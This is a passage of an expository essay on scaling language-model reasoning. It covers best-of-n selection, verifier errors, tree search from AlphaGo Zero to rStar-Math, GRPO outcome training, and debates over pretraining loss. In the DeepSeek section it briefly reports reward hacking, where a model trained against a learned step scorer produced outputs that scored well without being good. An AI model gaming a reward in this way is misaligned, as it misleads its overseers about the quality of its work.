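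Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced false positives more often. Some could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of samples. If a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even when computation is free. These results depend on thin test suites, a problem that a proof checker would not have. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) first measures a verifier's errors, then divides the budget between samples and checks.

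Reward models have a related weakness. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good target. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/N + ε√N

Here C measures how rare good answers are. If the model is right 1% of the time and the target is to always be right, C is 100. ε is the reward model's typical error on the model's answers. More samples shrink the first term, because a good answer is more likely to appear, but increase the second. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting ε to an eighth makes the best N four times as large. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss does grow like ε√N.

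The second term grows because selection can multiply the probability of a bad answer by n, just as it can for a good one. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one answer in a thousand. This hardly affects its average error, but several thousand samples will almost certainly include such an answer, and it will probably get the highest score. This is a mild version of Christiano's worry about brute-force search for insights.

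Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer grade-school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose among 8,192 samples. Compared with a single sample, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the weakest of four reward models and 13.1% higher with the strongest. They also designed a selection rule that limits how much weight any rare answer can gain. It removed the loss with the weakest reward model but had little or no advantage over plain best-of-n with the two strongest. Plain best-of-n can therefore still be worthwhile at thousands of samples if the reward model is good enough.

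### Where the method stands in 2026

The strongest models still gain a lot from extra attempts. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 points between pass@1 and pass@5, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gains 20.9. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and studies how much of such a gain a model can get by judging its own answers.

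One self-scoring method shuffles a model's answers into random groups of four, asks the model to score the answers in each group together, and repeats this with new groups until the average scores settle. With 128 answers per problem, it matched or beat earlier self-scoring methods. In tests of two small open models on mathematics, code and puzzles, accuracy leveled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 answers is correct. Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among eight attempts at command-line tasks, leveled off about 9 points below pass@8.

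To find out why, they looked at pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If the model ranks the wrong answer higher with probability p, the error splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The model's error in comparing two answers has two parts, squared bias and variance. Variance comes from inconsistent judgments, and averaging more judgments reduces it. Squared bias stays large if the model prefers the wrong answer most of the time. For example, if the model prefers the wrong answer in 70% of its judgments of a pair, averaging many judgments makes it choose wrongly almost every time. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough computation, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. In a preliminary test, using a different model as the judge reduced the bias, presumably because the two models made different mistakes.

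Many recent systems have the model read several answers and write a new one, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes. This avoids having to choose one answer, but it can spread errors. When Buvanesh and colleagues ran one such method for ten rounds on programming problems, increasing the pool from 8 answers to 128 lowered final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, a mistake spread from 5.8% of the first answers to 40% of the last ones. Discarding the lower-scoring half after each round nearly eliminated the mistake and raised accuracy on that problem from 40% to 87%.

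Researchers disagree about whether extra computation should go to more answers or to longer work on each one. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for longer work, because independent sampling soon runs out of easy problems and each new success then often takes exponentially more computation. Snell and colleagues had found that successive revisions did slightly better than independent answers. But Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent answers did better in newer reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They still did better when a perfect checker picked the best attempt from each method, so better selection doesn't fully explain the advantage.

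### What the gap says about where the ability comes from

The gap between coverage and selection means that on many problems the model can write a correct solution but the system cannot pick it out. Selection added no steps to these solutions. To check whether the steps were sound, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that reached the right answer to grade-school problems, and judged more than 90% of them valid. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 chains were valid, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key. The rare successes were therefore mostly ordinary chains of familiar steps, as the combining account predicts, although this check covered only easy mathematics.

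Finding the good chain of reasoning among the samples was a separate task that depended mostly on information about outcomes. Selecting from the same 10,000 samples per problem gave 98% on MATH with the answer key and about 41% without it. For models that have finished training, this supports the prediction that search over outcomes gains much less without a verifier. It doesn't show how the models learned the steps, because most of them had already been trained further after learning to predict text.

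Majority voting is also about the simplest amplified system one could build. It combines the answers of many copies of a model by a crude rule, with no outside check. It does better than a single copy, but the gains stop once the vote settles on the answer the copies give most often, much as Yudkowsky argued would happen to an amplifier without such a check. Self-scoring ran into a similar limit. These results are only weak evidence about decomposition, because every copy tackled the whole problem, whereas Christiano wanted the copies to divide it. A vote also ignores the reasoning behind the answers. Most of the correct-answer chains that Brown and colleagues read had sound reasoning, so an overseer reading the steps could have used evidence that the vote discarded.

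## When does searching through partial solutions help?

Best-of-n and majority voting compare only finished answers, so a mistake in the first step can waste everything written after it. Tree search also scores partial solutions and uses more computation on the promising ones. Most attempts to use it with language models borrow from Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind DeepMind's Go programs.

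### How AlphaGo Zero searches

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules, without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single neural network with two outputs for any position. One output, the prior, gives each possible move a probability. The other, the value, estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

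The search builds a tree in which every branch is a move. For each move a in a position s, the program stores the prior P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it has reached through that move. It runs many simulations, each with four stages. The program selects a path by repeatedly following the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a) until it reaches a new position. It expands the tree by adding that position's legal moves. It evaluates the position with the network, which supplies a value and priors for those moves. It then backs the value up along the path, adding one visit to each move and updating each average.

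Researchers call the selection rule PUCT. Its second term is

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all the moves from s, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. U is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 6/81, or 0.17. Move B has a prior of only 0.1 and a lower average of 0.05, but with just 4 visits its total is 0.05 + 1/5, or 0.25. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B keeps turning out badly, its average falls, its U shrinks, and the search goes back to A.

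AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, then chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. Older programs evaluated a position partly by playing quick games from it to the end, but AlphaGo Zero uses its network's value estimate instead.

### How the search trains the network

During training, AlphaGo Zero plays against itself and searches before every move. It records the position, the share of visits π(a) that each move received, and the eventual winner z, which is 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

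(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the value v toward the actual result of the game. The second moves the prior p(a) toward the search's choices. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. A new network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one.

After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, always playing the move with the highest prior, the same network was rated 3,055, well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee. Distillation made the network much stronger, but it remained 2,130 points below the search it was trained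 to predict.

Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* matches the parts of this loop to those of iterated amplification. The weak model is the prior and the value together. The tree search is the amplification step, because it calls the network many times to reach a better decision than one call would give. Training the prior on the search's choices is distillation. In Christiano's description, the loop needs only a way to improve a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and it converges toward a policy that the improvement no longer changes.

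The analogy between AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification fits the network's prior over moves better than its value estimate, which learns from the winner of each game. As Yudkowsky objected, a model that consults copies of itself gets no such signal. AlphaGo Zero's search favors a move only because of the positions it leads to. The system therefore has the structure of iterated amplification, but its amplification step is a search over outcomes.

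That search also found moves that imitation would have missed. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. An overseer who approved only familiar moves could have limited its progress.

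### Chess with and without search

Chess makes it easier to measure what search adds to a trained network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and plays without any explicit search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) included that transformer in a tournament with their own, which had 2.7 billion parameters and had trained on games written out as text. The first transformer was rated 2,926, and theirs was rated 2,923 without search.

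They then added search in two ways. In external search, a separate program ran Monte Carlo tree search and called the model for values, legal moves and the position after each move. The chess rating rose to 2,988 with 100 simulations, 3,131 with 500 and 3,209 with 2,000. These ratings are rough because Schultz and colleagues fitted them to Stockfish's ratings in fast games, which the searching versions would be too slow to play. But more simulations improved play in every game they tested. In Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 rating points and 1,000 added 401.

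For internal search, the model was trained on search trees written out as text, so that it listed moves, replies and values before choosing. In one position, its initial choice was wrong, but it found the only winning move after looking one step further. It also played better as it wrote out larger trees. A transformer can therefore learn to search in its own output, at least when its training data spell out the procedure.

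The chess transformers had most of their strength without searching during play. But that strength depended on earlier search, because both networks learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which Stockfish produces by searching. The 286 points that Schultz and colleagues gained with 2,000 simulations are therefore the benefit of adding search to a model already trained on the results of search.

### From moves to reasoning steps

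A program can search through a mathematical argument by treating each partial solution as a position and each possible next step, proposed by a language model, as a move. In Go, the network chooses among at most 362 moves, including passing, but a reasoning step can be almost any short piece of text, so the program samples a limited number of candidates. Even with 32 candidates at each of ten steps, there are about 10¹⁵ complete paths. A search can visit very few of these, and it can't find a step that the model doesn't propose.

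The search also needs a value for an unfinished argument, which usually comes from a step scorer, or process reward model. Some scorers learn from human judgments, like the one Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained in 2023 on steps that people had labeled. It scores each step locally, much as Christiano's overseer would. Other scorers learn from how often a step leads to a correct final answer, so they estimate outcomes, as the value in Go does.

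A score for whether a step is valid and a score for whether it helps reach the answer can disagree even when both are accurate. For example, "Fae is a mammal" was a valid step but didn't help the proof about the cat. Human labels are also expensive, so many recent systems generate labels automatically from final answers. A search that uses a scorer trained on these labels chooses steps by how likely they are to lead to a correct final answer.

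### A success with small models

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used tree search to train small models on about 747,000 math problems with known answers. The model writes each step in words together with Python code, and the program discards any step whose code doesn't run. After each complete solution, the search adds 1 to the score of every step on the path if the answer is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. It usually explores each problem 16 times, so steps that often lead to correct answers end up with high scores.

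These scores are too noisy to show which of two good steps is better. Guan and colleagues therefore used them only to pair clearly good steps with clearly bad ones, and trained a scorer to prefer the good step in each pair. They also trained the model on the highest-scoring correct solutions. The new model and scorer then ran the next round of search. Over four rounds, the search went from solving 60% of the training problems to solving 90%. A much larger model, with 236 billion parameters, generated the solutions in the first round.

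The main experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 58.8% on MATH. After four rounds, it scored 78.4% with a single answer and no search. Adding search at test time and picking the best of eight solutions raised this to 89.4%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong American high school students, the base model scored 0%. After four rounds, it scored 26.7% without search and 50.0% with search and 16 solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early outcome-trained model, scored 85.5% on MATH and 44.6% on AIME.

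Training on ordinary samples could have produced much of the first gain. When Guan and colleagues trained the base model on randomly sampled correct solutions, it scored 72.4% on MATH, compared with 78.4% when they trained it on solutions from the search. But the random samples came from the third-round model, which was itself developed using search.

Another experiment gives better evidence about the source of the gains. It kept the model from the first round and changed only the scorer that guided its search. By itself, the model scored 69.6% on MATH and 3.3% on AIME. With the first-round scorer, it reached 75.2% and 10.0%, and with the fourth-round scorer, it reached 87.0% and 43.3%. The first-round model could therefore already write the steps that most of these problems needed, and it mainly lacked a way to tell which steps led to a correct answer. That fits the view that capability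 comes from combining learned steps. But the scorer was trained to choose among steps using correct and incorrect final answers, so the combining depended on information about outcomes.

The case for tree search over simple sampling is weaker, because Guan and colleagues compared the methods using equal numbers of finished solutions rather than equal computation. Their search considers 32 candidates for every step. It generated an average of 15,693 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each finished AIME solution, while the model's training examples were at most 4,096 tokens long. Best-of-n could probably generate several times as many solutions with the same computation. The official chat version of the same Qwen model, using best-of-8 and a scorer ten times larger, reached 88.4% on MATH, one point behind rStar-Math. The gap was larger on AIME, where rStar-Math solved 15 of the 30 problems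 and best-of-16 solved 8.

### Failures with larger models and ready-made scorers

DeepSeek tried both step scorers and tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, and gave up on both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts its reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Training against a learned scorer also led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. The tree search ran over individual tokens and needed a fine-grained value model to guide it. That value model was hard to train, so DeepSeek couldn't reproduce AlphaGo Zero's repeated improvement.

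*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version of the model that was rewarded for its final answers instead, using simple rules that checked whether each answer was correct and in the right format. During training, its single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is well above rStar-Math's best score of 53.3%, but DeepSeek started from a far larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. DeepSeek's result does show that a model can reach high accuracy without tree search or step scorers.

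The rStar-Math and DeepSeek experiences conflict less than they seem to. rStar-Math limited its trees to 16 steps and could test each step's code, whereas a search over tokens may have to go thousands of levels deep. DeepSeek was also describing early attempts rather than a controlled comparison.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a more direct test, which used one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a ready-made step scorer from the same developer on 23 benchmarks. Best-of-8, which generates eight full solutions and picks the one whose last step scores highest, averaged 72.7%. Beam search, which repeatedly extends the few highest-scoring partial solutions and discards the rest, averaged 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2%. Neither difference from best-of-8 was statistically significant.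 But tree search generated considerably more text, so a comparison at equal computation would probably have favored best-of-8 more.

The model's eight samples included a correct answer 79.8% of the time, so better scoring could have helped. The scores were less reliable at earlier steps, where tree search depends on them most. Their correlation with final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Considering more options didn't help either. A search that always took the highest-scoring next step averaged 71.6% with 6 candidates per step and 71.2% with 20. As with best-of-n, a larger pool creates more chances to overrate a candidate, and in tree search that risk recurs at every step.

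Cinquin and colleagues tested only one model and one scorer. Their scorer did better on the kinds of problems it had trained on. This may help explain why Guan and colleagues got more from search with rStar-Math, whose scorer had trained on many searches by earlier versions of the model it guided.

### Which conditions favor search

| System and task | Without tree search | With tree search | What guides the search |
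|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3,055 Elo | 5,185 Elo | Value learned from game results |
| Schultz and colleagues, chess | 2,923 Elo | 3,209 Elo | Values learned from Stockfish |
| rStar-Math, AIME 2024 | 26.7% (one answer or best-of-16) | 50.0% | Scorer trained on the search's own results |
| Cinquin and colleagues, 23 mathematics benchmarks | 72.7% (best-of-8) | 71.2% to 71.9% | Ready-made step scorer |

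Search clearly helped most in games, although the Elo scales are not comparable with each other. In Go or chess, a program can list every legal move and use the rules to determine who has won. It can also play millions of games, which provides plenty of exact results for training the value estimate.

Search needs reliable value estimates because mistakes accumulate along a path. In the earlier ten-step example, choosing a useful step 90% of the time gave only a 35% chance of success. At 99%, a search that commits to one step at a time would succeed about 90% of the time. Keeping several paths open or returning to earlier ones makes mistakes less harmful but takes more compute. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recommends Monte Carlo tree search only when the reward model is at least 90% accurate, and best-of-n for simple tasks with a large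 compute budget. The 90% threshold is a rule of thumb, and the ten-step example suggests it should be higher for longer solutions.

Some comparisons using equal computation favor tree search. In *TreeRL* (2025), it produced more diverse and effective answers than independent sampling, and these answers were then used in reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a standard AlphaZero-style search on grade-school mathematics leveled off and then fell as its token budget grew, while a modified version kept improving. One of the changes was sequential halving, which spreads the budget evenly over the candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats. How a search divides its budget can therefore matter as much as whether it uses a tree. But *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a more recent survey, still lists computation and the quality of the scores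 as the two main bottlenecks, and reports a persistent gap between learned step scorers and perfect verifiers.

An exact check that takes little compute can make up for some of the other difficulties. In formal mathematics, each step can branch in an enormous number of ways, but a proof checker can reject invalid steps and confirm a finished proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a proof checker in this way. For ordinary mathematics problems, a known final answer partly serves the same purpose during training.

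Christiano's transit plan has none of these advantages. A human overseer could reject unsound steps, but would have to choose among the sound ones without anything like the millions of finished games that trained AlphaGo Zero's value estimate.

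## How does training on outcomes work, and how much of the gain is due to it?

After its attempts at tree search failed, DeepSeek had a model write each answer straight through and rewarded it mainly for the final result. The algorithm it used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't need a search tree or a scorer for individual steps. Like best-of-n, GRPO generates several answers and favors those that score well. But it also updates the model's weights, so the preference remains after training and can affect the model's answers to questions it has never seen.

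### How GRPO updates a model

The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program gives each answer a reward r. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

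Suppose a model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The total upward push on the two correct answers equals the total downward push on the six wrong ones.

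If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. But when all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. GRPO therefore depends on questions that the model already sometimes solves. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If a model solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of such groups would contain a correct answer.

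Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. If a correct answer includes a mistaken step that the model later abandoned, training reinforces that step too. Over many groups, steps that are equally common in right and wrong answers are reinforced about as much as they are discouraged, so the effects roughly cancel. Steps that tend to accompany success become more likely. No one checks whether those steps make sense, as Christiano's overseer was supposed to do.

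GRPO also limits how much training changes the model. A clipping rule removes the benefit of changing an answer's probability further once it has changed by a set factor since the model wrote it. A separate penalty, based on KL divergence, grows as the model diverges from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model.

### The ideal result is a reweighted base model

It is possible to work out exactly what a reward with this kind of penalty favors. Take a question x and let the reference be the base model. The aim is to choose a probability π(y|x) for each possible answer y so as to maximize

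average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The solution is

π\*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so π\*(y|x) is proportional to π_base(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). To prove that this is the best choice, take logarithms and rearrange the formula to get

r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

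Putting this in place of the reward turns the quantity to be maximized into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends only on reward. With β at 0.2 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the probability of each correct answer rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, relative to each wrong one. A model that was right 1% of the time would be right 60% of the time, and one that was right 0.01% of the time would reach 1.5%. If the base model gave correct answers zero probability, the optimum would also give them zero.

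Correct answers also keep their relative frequencies. If the base model reached the right number by a lucky guess twice as often as by a sound argument, the optimally trained model will too. As β gets smaller, wrong answers disappear, leaving the mixture of correct answers a user would get by sampling from the base model until a perfect checker accepted one. In this idealized case, outcome training distills test-time selection among answers the base model can already produce.

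### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula covers every answer the model could write, but training can only reward answers that the model does write. An answer with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in 62,500 groups of 16. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the question set. The model therefore wrote about 5.3 million answers in total, but only around 26 per question on average, which is far too few to make such a rare answer likely for any single question.

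The model made too few attempts at each question to have improved mainly by finding rare solutions and memorizing them. It had to learn habits that carried over between questions. The formula leaves this out because it treats every question separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a hard problem requires two habits, each of which the model shows once in 1,000 attempts, so that it solves the problem about once in a million. If training on easier problems rewarded each habit separately until each appeared half the time, the model would solve the hard problem in a quarter of its attempts, even if it had never earned a reward on it.

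DeepSeek also set β, the penalty's weight, at only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, about 25 times over the run. The penalty therefore discouraged the model from drifting far between replacements but set no fixed limit on its total distance from the base model.

Limited sampling makes real training weaker than the formula predicts on rare answers, while shared habits can make it much stronger. Researchers have to test by experiment whether outcome training can only bring out abilities the base model already had, because the formula does not prove it.

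### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero and o1 gained

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on AIME 2024 during reinforcement learning. It started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, and this stage of training used no worked examples of reasoning. Taking a majority vote among its answers raised the final score to 86.7%, far above the average for human competitors.

The model's chains of thought also grew much longer, and it started to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek didn't directly reward any of this. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the gain therefore came from allowing longer answers.

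DeepSeek did not reward R1-Zero for making its reasoning readable, and the model often mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. An overseer who required readable steps would also have lost some accuracy, though apparently only a little.

The research group Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, while leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text. So little training probably didn't build mathematical ability from nothing, but it could still have added something essential.

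OpenAI had published evidence of the same kind when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. One chart plotted accuracy on AIME against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and another against the computation the finished model used for thinking. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and spanned a factor of about 100, although OpenAI removed the numbers. Accuracy rose in a fairly straight line on both charts, from about 33% to 66% with more training and from about 20% to 80% with more thinking.

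### Better answers or longer ones

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, used these charts to separate two sources of the gains from turning a base model into a reasoning model. The reasoning model gives better answers even when its chain of thought is no longer than before, and it can also make good use of a much longer chain, about 30 times longer in his example. Ord found a notable gain from the first effect and a much larger one from the second.

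Reasoning training added perhaps 1% to the cost of training early reasoning models, but an answer with 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much to generate.

Ord then compared the slopes of the two o1 charts. The training line was about half as steep, so the same improvement required twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. He concluded that raising a typical benchmark score from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more thinking or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The o1 training chart alone implies around 4,000 times more reinforcement learning, if its gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase continues. Ord's better evidence is a later chart for o3, the next model in the series, where AIME accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training.

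Outcome training gets little information from each answer. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit, even when the answer is thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. According to Ord, reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

Ord's division is useful, but the larger of his two effects, the gain from longer thinking, depends on training too. Models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think for longer, and the extra tokens became valuable only after reinforcement learning had taught models how to use them. Reasoning models also tend to beat their base models in mathematics and science with thinking switched off, which confirms that the smaller effect, the gain from training alone, is real.

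### Was cheap reinforcement learning running out?

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of a million. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers then made little progress in scaling pretraining further and turned to reinforcement learning instead. Ord thought scaling reinforcement learning would soon become expensive too.

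Ord's argument rests on how little computation reinforcement learning used at first. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, a factor of 5.5. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected that other developers might get one more jump from a further tenfold increase, after which scaling up reinforcement learning would require large increases in total computation. He made an educated guess that matching the gain from one full GPT generation through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times more reinforcement learning computation.

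Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose scores kept rising over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Microsoft AI calls the improvement log-linear, meaning that each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of training by the same factor. This suggests that the method is stable, but also that it has the kind of diminishing returns Ord described.

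The result is only a weak test of Ord's forecast, which was about developers who have already made the gains that take little computation. Microsoft was still at the start of the curve, because its base model had seen no reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began. The model had learned from 30 trillion tokens of human-written material, with no text generated by language models, followed by further training that emphasized science, mathematics and code. Testing the forecast properly would require knowing how much computation went into each point on the curve for the largest models, which developers rarely disclose.

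Trends across the industry are less favorable to Ord. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several possible trends on four measures of capability, and on three of them reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, in which models have five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, although there was only about a year of earlier data. The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers, so they do not show that outcome training speeds up progress on work like Christiano's transit plan.

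In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that the acceleration had reached the leading developers at different times. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that both accelerations came from the move to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic made later. If so, the method raised the pace of progress for longer than the brief boost Ord's argument would suggest. But the data are sparse, and Anthropic's acceleration could have other explanations, such as its use of coding agents in its own research.

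Ord expected less progress from added computation because he thought pretraining had stalled as well. He was wrong about pretraining, which started to improve again in 2026.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

The evidence for that recovery came from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of how well the company's base models predict text. He argued that most of the many methods AI developers use are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can store likely text in fewer bits.

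Pachocki's measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over every token in a text, and a lower loss means better prediction.

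OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

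In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.2 predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier. OpenAI's models had become far more capable over that period, so Mowshowitz concluded that the progress came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning. This is probably the clearest evidence that much of the gain came from something other than better text prediction. It does not refute Pachocki, though, because better methods could have been getting more capability out of equally good predictors.

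Loss then began to fall about seven times as fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Other ways of fitting the trend give multiples from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

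gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gave an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thought OpenAI had fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and used computing power that had built up in the meantime, and called this "the null hypothesis to beat".

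If practical problems held back OpenAI's pretraining, then outcome training accounted for so much of the progress from 2023 to 2025 partly because pretraining wasn't contributing. So we can't tell much from those years about how large outcome training's share would be when both are contributing.

### Kaplan's reply and an attempt to divide the gain

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss, and that loss therefore misses much of what makes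 models capable.

Pachocki and Kaplan were debating whether loss could serve as a shared safety limit, so neither was trying to work out how much each cause contributed to progress. Their claims are compatible, because a model may need good pretraining before it can benefit from rewards, and rewards may still improve it a great deal in ways its loss can't measure. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

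A day later, three METR researchers considered why two broad indices of capability showed no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The share of OpenAI's progress that came from lower loss, rather than from better use of tokens, may have changed over time. This is close to Ord's distinction, but METR presents it as a hypothesis in an informal research note.

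In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to quantify the division using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the perplexity of each model's base model on text from after its training, then fitted an equation that predicted the finished model's score on Epoch's capability index from that perplexity and the release date.

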